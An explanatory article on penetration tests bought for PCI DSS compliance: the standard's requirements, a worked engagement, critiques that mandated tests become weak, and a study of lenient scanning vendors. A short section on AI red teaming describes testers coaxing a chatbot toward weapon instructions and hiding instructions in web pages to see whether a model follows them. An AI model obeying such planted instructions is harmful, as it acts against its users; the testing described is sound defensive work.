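# Penetration Testing Done for Compliance: The Criticism, the Industry's Fixes and Their Use for AI Red Teaming

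## What a compliance penetration test is

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, within agreed limits, to find and demonstrate its weaknesses. The testers use many of the same tools and tricks as criminals, but they work under a written agreement with the system's owner. Some owners buy a test to learn how an intruder would get in. Many others buy one mainly because a standard, contract or law requires it, and a test bought for that reason is a compliance test.

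The best-known obligation of this kind comes from PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose on firms that handle card data. The written rules require much more than critics' descriptions of compliance tests suggest. Since at least 2005, security practitioners have complained that these tests shrink into narrow, scheduled exercises meant to produce a pass.

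### Scans, tests and red team exercises

A vulnerability scan is an automated check for known weaknesses. Software compares what it finds on each machine (such as an old version of a program or an unsafe setting) with a database of flaws and produces a ranked list. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) puts the time needed at seconds to minutes per machine for a scan and days or weeks for a penetration test. A penetration test takes longer because a person has to think through the attack. After getting into one server, a tester will typically use it to attack whatever that server can reach, and so may show that two flaws of middling severity together give access to the customer database.

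A red team exercise is a longer simulated attack on a whole organisation. It imitates a particular adversary and tests whether the defenders notice and respond. The attackers may try to walk into the building or send phishing e-mails, which trick staff into giving up passwords or opening malicious files.

In practice, the boundaries between types of assessment are unclear. For *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people in and around the British testing industry, including testing firms, their clients and the bodies that set rules for both. They concluded that clients were receiving ambiguous and inconsistent services, and described the boundary between a scan and a test as the most controversial.

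Knowles and colleagues ask how much manual review of a scanner's results turns a scan into a penetration test, and leave the question open. The card industry is fairly strict about this. The PCI Security Standards Council's 2015 guidance counts manual verification of the results as part of an ordinary scan, so an analyst who runs a scanner, spends an afternoon removing the false alarms and sends the client what is left has only done a scan. The current standard, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), goes further. Under it, a penetration test is inadequate if the tester only tries to exploit the flaws on the scanner's list.

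It is harder to decide whether a test without exploitation counts as a penetration test. A tester may find a flaw that would probably give control of a server, but only record it because the client fears a crash. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing* (2008) distinguished a penetration test from a scan by the attempt to exploit weaknesses. By 2015 the council was advising client and tester to agree beforehand on "the degree of exploitation, if any", and wanted reports to include weaknesses that the tester had good reason not to exploit. Under the current standard, a penetration test "usually includes" exploitation. Leaving one fragile server alone therefore seems acceptable. An engagement in which nobody tries to exploit anything fits the council's description badly, since the council still gives the aim of a penetration test as an attempt by "a competent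 manual attacker" to exploit weaknesses.

The standard also uses the name "penetration test" for what is, by technique, a scan. Firms often separate the part of their network that handles card data from the rest, which is called segmentation, and the standard requires penetration tests of that separation. The techniques the PCI Security Standards Council suggests for these tests are host discovery and port scanning, which check which machines answer and on which channels.

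The line between a penetration test and a red team exercise is also unclear. In one worked example from the PCI Security Standards Council's 2015 guidance, the tester sends phishing e-mails to a hosting company's administrators and tries to enter the data centre unannounced, all within a PCI test. The two differ more clearly in how they treat detection. The council advises clients to configure systems that automatically block attacks so that they do not interfere with a penetration test, because the test is meant to show how weak the services are once those systems fail. A red team exercise needs those systems running because it partly tests them and the people who monitor them.

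### Who imposes PCI DSS, and on whom

Five card companies (American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa) formed the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard but does not enforce it. The card companies and the banks that deal with shops on their behalf enforce it by contract, since a business must accept the rules in order to take cards. According to Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), Mastercard decides who must prove compliance, tracks it, and can impose escalating fines on firms that fall short.

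Under the standard, a merchant is any organisation that accepts payment cards for goods or services. Its acquiring bank, or acquirer, handles those payments. The merchant sends its proof of compliance to the acquirer, which reports to Mastercard where the rules require it. Mastercard does not accept documents directly from the merchant.

A qualified security assessor (QSA) is a company that the council has qualified to judge whether a merchant meets the standard as a whole. An approved scanning vendor (ASV) is a company that the council has approved to scan the merchant's systems from the internet. Neither has to carry out the penetration test. The merchant may use an outside firm or its own staff, provided that the testers are qualified and organisationally independent of the people who run the systems.

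Larger merchants face closer checks on their compliance. Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* requires a full annual assessment for merchants with more than six million Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year. The result is signed by a QSA, by a certified assessor on the merchant's own staff or, unless the law forbids it, by one of the merchant's executives. Merchants with between one and six million transactions fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, and for several versions of it they must also bring in a QSA or a certified internal assessor. The smallest merchants must comply with the standard but generally do not have to prove it to Mastercard.

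Organisations other than card companies also require penetration tests. Knowles and colleagues observed in 2016 that testing was rapidly becoming a mandatory part of many organisational standards. The British government calls one kind of penetration test an IT Health Check, and its CHECK scheme certifies firms and individuals to carry it out.

### What the current version requires

The current version of the standard is 4.0.1, dated June 2024. The PCI Security Standards Council still treated it as current when it invited comments on it in its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026). Scans and penetration tests both fall under requirement 11, but the numbering within it has changed, which can confuse readers of older documents. Penetration testing is requirement 11.3 in the council's papers of 2008 and 2015, but it is 11.4 in version 4, where 11.3 covers scans.

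| Requirement | Activity | Minimum frequency | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3.1 | Vulnerability scan from inside the network | Every three months | Qualified staff or an outside firm |
| 11.3.2 | Vulnerability scan from the internet | Every three months | An approved scanning vendor |
| 11.4.2, 11.4.3 | Penetration tests from inside and from outside | Every 12 months | Qualified staff or an outside firm |
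| 11.4.5 | Penetration test of the segmentation, if the firm uses any | Every 12 months | Qualified staff or an outside firm |

Significant changes to the systems trigger further scans and tests. Since 31 March 2025, the quarterly internal scans must also be "authenticated", meaning the scanner logs in to each machine that accepts logins, which lets it find flaws that are invisible from the network.

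The PCI Security Standards Council requires the penetration test to cover the whole perimeter of the cardholder data environment and the critical systems around it. This environment includes the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data, and any system with an unrestricted connection to them. The testers must attack applications, such as a web shop, as well as the network underneath. The client must then fix the exploitable weaknesses, in an order based on its own risk assessment, and have the test repeated to confirm that the fixes work.

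A firm can pass or fail the external scan because the PCI Security Standards Council publishes criteria for a "passing scan". The council holds that the penetration test "is not truly a 'test'", since nobody can classify its outcome as a pass or a fail. The best result is a list of weaknesses that the client did not know about, and a test that finds nothing usually reflects badly on the tester. The council's 2008 supplement, however, seemed to set a pass mark, because it told firms to fix and retest "until the test is clean".

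"Passing a penetration test" is shorthand for passing the assessment of requirement 11.4. The assessor reads the scope of work and the results of the latest penetration test, interviews staff, checks that the client has fixed the problems the tester found, and decides whether the requirement is met.

### An engagement from agreement to report

Manuals divide a penetration test into different stages. *Penetration Testing for System Security* (Zhang, Xing and Li, 2025) describes a four-stage scheme from NIST, the US standards institute, and a seven-stage scheme from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard. Three phases are enough here: agreement, testing and reporting.

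Suppose a retailer has 400 machines. Twenty of them, including the servers behind the tills and the payment database, make up its cardholder data environment. Segmentation separates these from the other 380, which include office laptops, stock systems and security cameras. The retailer takes enough card payments for a QSA to assess it every year, and it also hires an outside firm each year for a five-day penetration test.

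**Agreement.** The retailer, as the client, defines its cardholder data environment and proposes the scope, which lists what the testers may attack and what they must leave alone. The scope includes the twenty machines and any others that could endanger them, such as the server that checks administrators' passwords. Client and tester then write down the rules of engagement, which cover when the testers may work, how far they may exploit a flaw, and whom they call if they find card data or signs of a real intruder.

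They also decide how much the testers will know at the start. The client tells the testers nothing in a black-box test, everything in a white-box test, and something in between in a grey-box test. The PCI Security Standards Council sees little value in black-box testing for PCI purposes, because the testers spend paid time discovering what the client could have told them. So our retailer hands over a network diagram, a chart of how card data flows through its systems, and a list of the networks it believes are cut off from the twenty machines.

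Finally, the parties agree on a point at which the test will end, although an intruder would continue past it. In one of the council's worked examples, an online clothing retailer and its testers decide that no further testing is necessary once the tester has extracted data from either of two databases or gained command-line access to any server in the group that runs the websites.

**Testing.** The testers first compare the client's list with what they can find themselves. In the same example, they find a backup site missing from the list, and the client adds it. Automated tools then map the services on each machine and suggest possible flaws. The rest of the work is mostly manual. The testers try to exploit the flaws, and from every machine they take over, they look for a way into the next. At our retailer, they would also plug into the office network and check whether anything on it can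 reach the twenty machines.

Another of the PCI Security Standards Council's examples shows why that last step can matter. A chain of six clothing shops believes that the tills in each shop are on a separate network. The testers examine two shops, having been told that all six are set up identically. They find that a firewall allows unrestricted traffic from the general shop network to the tills, and that the till server runs an application that still accepts its default password.

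Segmentation also affects how much time testers can spend on each machine. Five eight-hour days give them 40 hours, or two hours for each of our retailer's twenty in-scope machines if they divide the time evenly and write the report on another day. Without adequate segmentation, the PCI Security Standards Council treats the entire network as in scope for the assessment, so the same 40 hours would have to cover 400 machines, at six minutes each.

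**Report.** The PCI Security Standards Council takes the view that a bare list of vulnerabilities does not meet the purpose of the test. Its 2015 guidance suggests that the report describe the scope, the methods, any restrictions on the testers and how the attack went, and list each finding with its severity and the machines affected. After the client fixes the problems, the testers try the same attacks again and record the result in an updated report.

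The reason for buying the test begins to show at this stage. The online clothing retailer in the council's example corrects all its high and medium findings within 90 days. Two low findings remain: its websites are open to an attack that would knock them offline, and the backup site has no working intrusion prevention. The council acknowledges that these are "serious issues for a retailer", but says the client need not fix them to get a clean report because they are not relevant to PCI. A retailer that had commissioned the same test out of concern for its business would probably not have treated them as low priorities.

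The report then goes to the assessor as evidence. The acquiring bank reviews the assessor's report on the merchant's overall compliance, so it learns of the penetration test secondhand. The bank is a relying party, an outsider that acts on the result of a test it did not run.

### AI red teaming

AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model, or of a product built on one, for harmful behaviour, misuse or security flaws. It takes its name from the red team exercise, but the target is usually software rather than an organisation. A tester might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, or hide an instruction in a web page to see whether a model reading the page will follow it. The model's developer usually commissions the work from its own staff, contractors or specialist firms. Businesses that build products on someone else's model may commission their own tests, and government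 bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models.

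## The argument that mandatory tests become weak tests

### The complaint from 2005 to 2017

In December 2005, a web-hosting engineer asked a security mailing list for advice about a client whose website could not get its PCI certificate (Gonzalez, 2005, *PCI DSS Compliance*). The site's defences had detected and blocked the assessor's scanner. Gonzalez asked whether the assessor's request to let the scanner through was "plain stupid".

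The assessor had a reason for it. In the same thread, Johnson (2005) replied for an approved PCI testing vendor that Visa wanted to know what would happen to card data if the firewall failed. The PCI Security Standards Council gives a similar reason today. The vendor added that in most of its engagements the client controlled the schedule and configured its own security measures "to ensure a compliant experience". The vendor sold these tests and seems to have meant this as reassurance, but later critics complained about this same kind of client control.

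The sharpest attack in the thread came from Pete Herzog of ISECOM, which publishes its own testing method. In *PCI DSS Compliance*, Herzog (2005) called an automated scan that nobody checks for false alarms or missed flaws "a scam" and "mostly worthless". Wright (2005), who worked for the accountancy firm BDO, replied that an unverified scan did not meet the standard anyway, and that vendors who tested badly should lose their approval. Wright also observed that a company that seeks such a test is seeking compliance, and not necessarily security. The rest of the complaint depends on this observation.

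*PCI DSS Compliance* (Collins, 2005) quotes a message from the end of the month in which Herzog extended the argument from scans to penetration tests. Herzog wrote that requiring a penetration test was "barely better" than requiring a scan if the tester started with no knowledge of the network. Herzog argued that such a test measured the tester's skill and could only make the client look good. A test by someone who knew the network and its alarms, in Herzog's view, would do more for cardholders and card issuers.

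By 2007 critics were also accusing merchants of shopping for lenient vendors. Jeremiah Grossman, the founder of WhiteHat Security, told Vaas (2007), in *Security Experts*, that some customers had wanted to argue about the severity of his firm's findings because they needed to pass PCI. WhiteHat sent them to another vendor that it thought would pass them more easily. Grossman had a commercial reason to criticize competitors, since WhiteHat was one of 135 approved scanning vendors, but that motive does less to explain why he admitted sending customers to one.

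Two conference talks in 2011 criticized penetration testing for different reasons. *The 99¢ Heart Surgeon Dilemma* (Friedli, 2011) was about bad workmanship. Stefan Friedli, who led the red team at the Swiss firm scip AG, had met companies that paid thousands of dollars for a penetration test and received a "spiced up Nessus report" (Nessus is a widely used vulnerability scanner). Haroon Meer, of the research company Thinkst, questioned the value of good tests. His argument, published by Thinkst as an annotated talk titled *Penetration Testing considered Harmful Today*, is different from the complaint about compliance and larger, so it is discussed separately below.

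Michel (2017) made the fullest version of the complaint about compliance in *The Validity of Penetration Tests*, published in the journal of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. Michel treats a penetration test as research and argues that its conclusions often do not hold outside the conditions of the study, because the client has restricted the scope to get a favourable result. In one drastic case, the client supplied two network addresses to represent the security of an entire cloud infrastructure. Michel also quotes the writer Micah Zenko, who held that a test compelled by regulators or insurers usually becomes "a perfunctory, check-the-box exercise, scoped as narrowly as possible".

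Michel was a penetration tester at Coalfire Labs, part of a company that sells such tests, though he wrote in a personal capacity. Nearly everyone who makes this complaint works in the industry. They have seen the practice firsthand, but most of them would also benefit if clients came to distrust cheap tests.

### The argument, premise by premise

None of these texts sets the argument out in full. Put together, they support something like this:

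1. The client wants a pass and has little interest in what else the test might find.
2. The client chooses the tester and the scope.
3. It is hard to see how good a test was.
4. The relying party accepts any pass.
5. Therefore tests drift towards the narrow and the cheap.

**The client wants a pass.** This claim about motive is clearly true of some clients. In a debate on PCI excerpted in Financial Cryptography's *load up on Steel, and shoot it out!* (2010), one speaker quotes a chief information officer whose firm had cut a project to defend against targeted attacks: "I might get hacked, but I will get fined." That makes sense as budgeting, because the fine for non-compliance is predictable and the break-in may never happen.

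The share of clients who think this way is much less clear. *What you don't know about compliance…*, an undated article by the testing firm Netragard, puts it at roughly 80% of the businesses that approach the company. Netragard does not say how it counted, and it sells the expensive alternative. A commenter whom Vaas quotes guessed half, and added that many merchants had a lot to lose and really tried to be secure. Motives can also differ within a client firm. Grossman told Vaas that clients' technical staff often asked him for leverage, because they wanted to fix the holes and their management did not.

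**The client chooses the tester and the scope.** This is largely true under PCI DSS. The standard's rules on scope and independence limit the choice, but the client still draws the network diagram. Michel reports scopes that left out the systems controlling who could log in to everything else, and tests too short for a full compromise. He accepts that some of this is innocent, because a client may not understand its own inventory or may discover the mistake only after the test.

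**The quality of a test is hard to judge from its report.** A report with three minor findings may mean that the network is well defended or that the tester did too little work, and the text looks much the same in either case. It matters a great deal who cannot tell the difference, because a client that cannot judge the test has a different problem from a bank that cannot.

**The relying party accepts any pass.** This overstates the problem in PCI DSS. If a merchant has a qualified security assessor (QSA), the assessor can refuse to accept a weak test. But the acquiring bank learns of the test only through the assessor, whom the merchant also hires. In *Some Follow-Up Questions for Bob Russo, General Manager of the PCI Council*, the independent analyst Rich Mogull (Rich, 2009) asks whether the council would do anything about "QSA shopping", in which companies move from one assessor to the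 next until they find a lenient one.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If banks rejected weak tests, a client that cared only about passing would have to buy a strong one. If the bank picked the tester, the client's preference for an easy tester would matter little. The argument holds even if testers are honest, provided that firms that find more problems lose customers to firms that find fewer, as WhiteHat did, and that the remaining firms notice.

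"Cheap" here has to mean cheap to carry out. Netragard says compliance tests often cost the client more than good ones, because sellers charge by the number of network addresses. A client with ten addresses pays for ten, even if only one is in use. Netragard has a commercial interest in making this point, since it prices its own tests differently, but a client can indeed overpay for very little testing.

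### When buyers cannot tell a good test from a bad one

Meer told his audience that penetration testing companies "almost perfectly demonstrate" what economists call a market for lemons. The idea comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon, meaning a bad one, but the buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so those owners stop selling.

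An example with invented prices shows how this would work for penetration tests. A thorough test costs the testing firm $20,000, mostly for skilled people's time. A relabelled scan, which is a scanner's output presented as a penetration test, costs its seller $3,000. The buyers all want to find their weaknesses, and a thorough test is worth $30,000 to them and a scan $5,000. Half of the firms sell thorough tests and half sell relabelled scans, but their proposals look alike.

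A buyer who cannot tell the proposals apart is equally likely to get a thorough test or a scan, so the buyer will pay no more than the average value of the two, $17,500. A thorough test costs $20,000 to carry out, so the thorough firms withdraw. Buyers eventually realise that only scans are left and cut their offers to $5,000 or less. At a price of $25,000, a buyer and a thorough firm would each have gained $5,000, but the buyer cannot know that the $25,000 would buy a thorough test.

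Whether the market collapses depends on how many bad sellers there are. If a share *q* of the firms are thorough, a purchase is worth 5,000 + 25,000*q* dollars on average, which reaches $20,000 when *q* is 0.6. Thorough firms can therefore stay in business as long as they make up at least 60% of the market. Even then their position is precarious, because at a price of $20,000 they only break even, while firms selling relabelled scans make $17,000 on every job, which attracts more sellers of scans.

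With many grades of quality instead of two, the result can be worse. In Akerlof's formal model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth three-quarters of *p* to a buyer. Nobody will pay *p* for that, whatever *p* is, so no cars sell.

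Others had applied the idea to security before Meer did. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) reproduces a passage arguing that poor security products predominate because users who cannot tell good antivirus software from bad might as well buy the $10 product as the $20 one. Schneier (2007), in *How Security Companies Sucker Us With Lemons*, gives the example of Secustick, a memory stick whose makers said it would erase itself after too many wrong passwords. Testers at Tweakers.net found that it had no such feature and did not encrypt the data. Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, admitted that he could not tell from the outside whether a competitor's stick was any better.

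A high price is weak evidence of a good test, because a seller of relabelled scans can charge as much as a thorough firm. Friedli compares this to surgery: nobody wants heart surgery from a drunk with a pocket knife who charges $100, even if he raises his price to $100,000 and wears a white coat bought with his last patient's money.

A more basic objection to the lemons model is that the seller may not know the quality either. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argues that neither side of a security sale has enough information to make a rational decision. Venture in Security's *Cybersecurity is not a market for lemons* later took the same position. I think the objection applies to only half of what the buyer of a penetration test would like to know. It fits the result, because not even the testing firm can know which flaws it missed. Akerlof's lemons model still fits the effort,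 because the firm knows, and can hide from the buyer, whether a skilled person spent five days on the network or a junior one spent an afternoon tidying up a scanner's output.

### When buyers want only the pass

The lemons model assumes a buyer who wants quality and cannot recognise it, which doesn't describe many of the clients in the complaint. Suppose a retailer values a pass at $50,000, because it avoids fines and can keep taking cards, and places no value on the findings themselves. A relabelled scan at $5,000 leaves it $45,000 better off. A thorough test at $25,000 leaves it $25,000 better off, or only $10,000 if the test finds flaws that cost $15,000 to fix before the retest. If the assessor will accept either report, the retailer buys the scan, even if it can judge the quality of both perfectly.

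| | Cannot tell the tests apart | Can tell the tests apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants to find weaknesses** | Offers $17,500, and thorough firms withdraw | Buys the thorough test |
| **Wants only the pass** | Buys whatever is cheapest | Buys the relabelled scan on purpose |

Akerlof mentions a closer parallel in passing: Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good. He notes that people can presumably tell the two kinds of coin apart, and that they spend the bad ones because both exchange at the same rate. A pass works the same way if it is worth the same to the client whichever test produced it.

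The evidence that some buyers behave like this comes mainly from the market for PCI scans. Grossman thought merchants looked for whichever vendor was "most likely to find the least". Mogull told Vaas that companies openly threatened to leave a vendor that was too tough and switch to one that would pass them. Both accounts suggest that these customers understood what they were buying, since a merchant has to know something about how much each vendor finds to pick the one that finds least.

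The two cases need different fixes. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as ways for honest sellers to show their quality. Friedli, in a later version of *The 99¢ Heart Surgeon Dilemma*, advises buyers to ask to speak to the testers, look closely at sample reports and be ready to walk away. These measures help clients who want a good test, but clients who want only the pass can use the same information to avoid thorough testers. They will buy a better test only if the relying party refuses weak ones, if someone else chooses the tester, or if a weak test has some other bad consequence for them. A licence can help in both cases, but in the second only if the licensing body sets a minimum standard and removes firms that fall below it.

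In practice the two kinds of buyer share a market, and clients who want only a pass can harm those who need a real test by keeping the sellers of relabelled scans in business. Netragard complains that these sellers advertise their product as first-rate testing and draw in clients with a real need. In the invented example, a mandate that brought in enough sellers of scans to push the thorough firms below 60% would leave the careful buyer without a good test, even though nothing about that buyer had changed.

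### The defence of mandates as a minimum

Defenders of PCI DSS reply that critics compare a compliance test with a good test, when many firms would otherwise have had no test. Lyal Collins, who advised firms that handled card data, made this argument in the 2005 thread. Collins wrote that security staff are generally bad at getting money, and that an industry-wide rule wins commitment from the people who control the budget. Collins also knew that for one client with 150 staff, meeting a single requirement on just one of its three payment systems would take about 5% of annual revenue and at least a year of someone's work.

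Collins bet that people would still be having the same argument in 2010, and they were. One speaker in that year's debate compared compliance to homework, saying that children would play outside all day if nobody made them do it. *Five Reasons to Dislike PCI DSS* (Chuvakin, 2009) had already called the standard a starting point for organisations that "would otherwise not start AT ALL". Chuvakin added that a firm that fakes its security should blame itself, not the standard. Mogull, who called PCI DSS deeply flawed, still came to think that it had done more for security than any other regulation or industry initiative of the previous ten years. He had seen large retailers encrypt data from their tills for the first time.

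The defence is stronger for the standard as a whole than for its penetration test. A firewall blocks some traffic even if the firm installed it grudgingly, but the value of a test depends on what the tester finds and what the client then fixes. PCI DSS requires the client to fix exploitable weaknesses, so a firm that has never looked at its network will probably gain something even from a poor test, such as the removal of a default password. Netragard rejects this and compares weak testing to testing bulletproof vests with squirt guns. The comparison is fair where somebody relies on the result, as the wearer of the vest would, but it does not show that a firm is worse off for having fixed a few flaws than for having fixed none.

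Mandates could still do harm among firms that would have done better without them. *Compliance vs. Security* (Lane, 2009) reports Joshua Corman's charge that organisations had based their security policy on PCI DSS and were ignoring state-backed attackers. Lane agreed with only some of it. The firm that cut its project against targeted attacks because of the threat of a fine is an example of what Corman described. Suppose that, without a mandate, 80 firms in 100 would buy no test and 20 would buy a thorough one. A mandate can lead the 80 to buy a weak test and tempt some of the 20 to downgrade. Both sides can then be right about some firms, but the overall effect depends on numbers that neither side gives. The interviews by Knowles and colleagues and an experiment with PCI scanners provide firmer evidence than these anecdotes.

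### Meer's claim that even good tests answer the wrong question

Meer's criticism would apply even if every client sincerely wanted a good test. He excluded tests with absurdly narrow scopes ("only test these 2 IPs") and tests by incompetent people. He claimed that even with a good scope and good testers, a penetration test "probably shouldn't be your first thought".

The argument rests on zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Meer asked friends in the industry how many good zero-days they would need to get from outside a typical client's network to its most valuable data. He expected about three, but almost everyone said one. These clients had paid for penetration tests for years, and a single zero-day would still have given an attacker virtually everything.

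Attackers could also get a zero-day. Meer cited an estimate of $5,000 to $10,000 for one, and a case in which a researcher sold one for $50,000. A tester can rarely get one within an engagement. Another researcher estimated that creating one takes about 450 hours, and a five-day test has 40. Buying zero-days for testers would not solve the problem either, because the test would not show what someone with different ones could do.

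A test follows one route in. One tester might use a zero-day, another a reused password, and a third a deceptive e-mail to a member of staff. Each would get in and write a valid report that missed the other two routes. Meer noticed that reports were still full of server flaws when the web browser had become the weakest program on most machines. He thought a client would benefit more from asking how the chief executive could browse the web without risking everything than from asking whether a tester could break in. A separate device might be enough. He made an exception for a firm that had already done a great deal to protect itself and wanted to know whether a tester could still break in.

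The poll is weaker evidence than Meer makes it sound in the talk. He does not say how many people he asked, and they were estimating rather than reporting what they had done. He also does not compare the results with firms that had never bought a test. If an attacker could break into those firms without a zero-day, then forcing the attacker to spend $10,000 is an improvement. One reader of Thinkst's *Penetration Testing considered harmful today* (2012), a blog post about the talk, suggested that many firms accept the risk of zero-days and use tests to keep out less capable intruders.

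The longest reply came from SensePost, a company whose core business included security testing. *Pentesting in the spotlight* (2012) disputes the idea that many people present testing as the solution to insecurity. It compares testing to a cholesterol test, which does not prevent heart attacks but is still useful, because the patient can change diet or take a drug and a second test shows whether that worked. The reply also asks why Meer singled out zero-days, since a malicious administrator, a compromised supplier or a back door in purchased software could change the outcome just as much, and testers usually leave those out as well.

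The comparison with cholesterol works for a patient who wants to know the result. SensePost was describing its own customers, most of whom, it said, used tests as part of a broader strategy, whereas a client who needs a certificate by a deadline is using the test for a different purpose. The point about other threats extends Meer's argument more than it answers it, because it adds to the things a good test can miss. SANS's *What's the point of application pen testing* quotes the software security writer Gary McGraw, who similarly says that passing a test gives "very little assurance" that an application can withstand attack, because nobody can say how many failed attempts are enough.

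The two sides were closer on what to do. Meer wanted testers to have "zero-day cards" that they could play in place of a real flaw, and SensePost liked the idea. SensePost preferred threat modelling, in which client and tester map the organisation, list everything that could go wrong, rank the list, and test only the items near the top. Meer likewise wanted clients to begin by working out who their opponents were and what they had to protect. Smith (2012) agreed with Meer in a mailing-list post, *Penetration Testing considered harmful today*, and called standard tests "nearly useless" for big business. Smith added that realistic testing is hard to adopt because it is expensive and slow, and the usual way of agreeing a scope leaves no room for it. Smith sold simulations of specific attackers, which cost more than standard tests.

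## What a passed test says about security: the evidence

Critics and defenders of compliance tests have argued mostly from experience. Some firmer evidence exists on how well a pass indicates security, but much of it concerns automated scans or PCI DSS as a whole rather than penetration tests.

A bank learns something from a pass only if insecure firms are less likely to get one than secure firms. Suppose half of the firms seeking a certificate are secure and all of those pass. If one in five of the insecure firms also passes, 83% of certified firms are secure. If four in five of them pass, the figure is 56%, hardly better than the 50% the bank could have assumed without any test. So the bank needs to know how often insecure firms pass.

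### An experiment with six scanning services

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao examined what passing an automated scan shows about a site's security. They built a working online shop, planted 35 flaws in it and connected it to a dummy payment system. A scanner on the internet cannot detect six of the flaws, such as card numbers stored unencrypted. It can in principle detect the other 29, and card industry rules require a merchant to fix 26 of those before a scanning vendor certifies the site.

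The researchers then ordered scans from six commercial services, as an ordinary merchant would. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers fixed only what that service required and repeated the scan until it certified the shop. A real merchant could have kept any remaining flaws and still held a certificate.

| Service | Approved vendor? | Advertised price | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when certified | Must-fix flaws left, of 26 |
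|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 8 | 8 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 19 | 17 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 19 | 17 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 17 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 26 | 23 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many flaws remained. The numbers above follow from the fixes that its text describes, and they match its flaw-by-flaw results. The totals at the foot of those results are one lower for every service except Scanner 6: 7, 15, 18, 18 and 25.

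On either count, all six services certified a shop that should have failed. Sometimes they had missed the flaw. None of them noticed that the shop sent login details without encryption, and none found either of the two places where an attacker could type database commands into a login form and have the site run them (SQL injection). They missed these flaws even though each service sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Rahaman and colleagues later ran four general website scanners, which did little better. Only one of them found an SQL injection flaw, and it missed the other one. Automated tools in general seem to be poor at finding this kind of flaw.

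In other cases the service found the flaw and certified the shop anyway. All six services detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the PCI Security Standards Council's scanning guidelines, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. Scanners 1 and 4 passed the shop with eight flaws they had reported themselves. The experiment cannot show why, but the cause may have been commercial leniency of the kind Grossman described in 2007, or just badly chosen settings.

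The results fit the lemons model fairly well. Scanners 1 and 4 use the same engine, but one costs six times as much as the other, and the cheapest approved service left fewer flaws than either. A merchant who wanted the best scan would have struggled to identify it. Some vendors forbid customers from publishing benchmark results, so Rahaman and colleagues could not name the services.

Among the approved vendors, the strictest service required 21 fixes and the laxest 10. A merchant who tried both would have noticed the difference, and one who wanted only a certificate could have chosen the laxer service. The council told the researchers that it uses customer feedback to decide when to warn vendors or remove them from its list. That feedback could expose a service that wrongly fails sites, but customers have little reason to complain about one that passes them too easily.

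A certificate still had some value, because every service made the researchers remove at least three flaws: a database with no password, folders that any visitor could browse, and a debugging feature that attackers can misuse. A bank could infer from a pass that those three flaws were absent, at least on the day of the scan.

These numbers can't be carried over to penetration tests, because Rahaman and colleagues tested automated scans, and a competent human tester should attack a login form by hand. Two of the six services were not approved vendors, so their certificates would not have satisfied the standard. The researchers included them because they had found shops using such services. They chose the other four for reputation and price, so those four are a poor sample of the 97 approved vendors on the council's list at the time.

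Assessments of small merchants nevertheless rely heavily on scans. Most of these merchants never see an outside assessor and instead answer a questionnaire about themselves and have their sites scanned. Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could check the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version for merchants, which leaves the bank to take the merchant's word for the rest.

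### Flaws in 1,203 real shops

If scanning services pass insecure sites, real shops should have the same flaws. Rahaman and colleagues wrote a scanner that could run 17 of the 29 checks without disturbing a live site, and ran it on 1,203 websites that accepted cards. They found at least one must-fix flaw on 1,031 sites, or 86%, and two or more on 43%. The share with at least one was 82% among sites from the top of a traffic ranking and 95% among those from the bottom. When they checked the results for 100 sites by hand, they found one false alarm.

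The 86% figure makes the sites look less secure than they were. The most common must-fix flaw, on 63% of the sites, was loading a script from another website without checking that nobody had altered it. An altered script can steal card numbers as customers type them, but the researchers worked out the flaw's severity score themselves, and only one of the six services in their experiment had reported it. More obvious failures were rarer. About 14% of the sites let sensitive information travel unencrypted, and 5% exposed their database to the internet.

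The researchers also assumed, without knowing, that these shops had passed a scan, because banks require merchants to show that they comply. Some shops may never have sent their bank a scan report, in which case the fault lies with the bank's checking. Others may have passed honestly and then changed something.

The three flaws that all six services had insisted on fixing were rare or absent among the scanned shops. The scanner found no shop with an open database that lacked a password, none with browsable folders, and only 43 (4%) with the debugging feature switched on. Perhaps shops do fix the flaws that the services refuse to pass. But the survey had no unscanned shops for comparison, so it can't rule out that these flaws are rare everywhere.

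### Interviews with testers and their clients

The evidence on penetration tests themselves is weaker. Knowles and colleagues noted in 2016 that nobody had yet empirically reviewed how effective penetration testing was in practice. They asked the people involved how engagements went, in 46 interviews lasting 20 minutes to two hours, but they did not measure effectiveness either.

Of the 54 people interviewed, 32 came from testing firms, 15 were clients and 7 came from bodies such as government departments and certification schemes, according to an earlier account of the same interviews by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*. The clients' employers ranged from firms with fewer than ten staff to a financial institution with more than a thousand, and five of the clients worked in local government.

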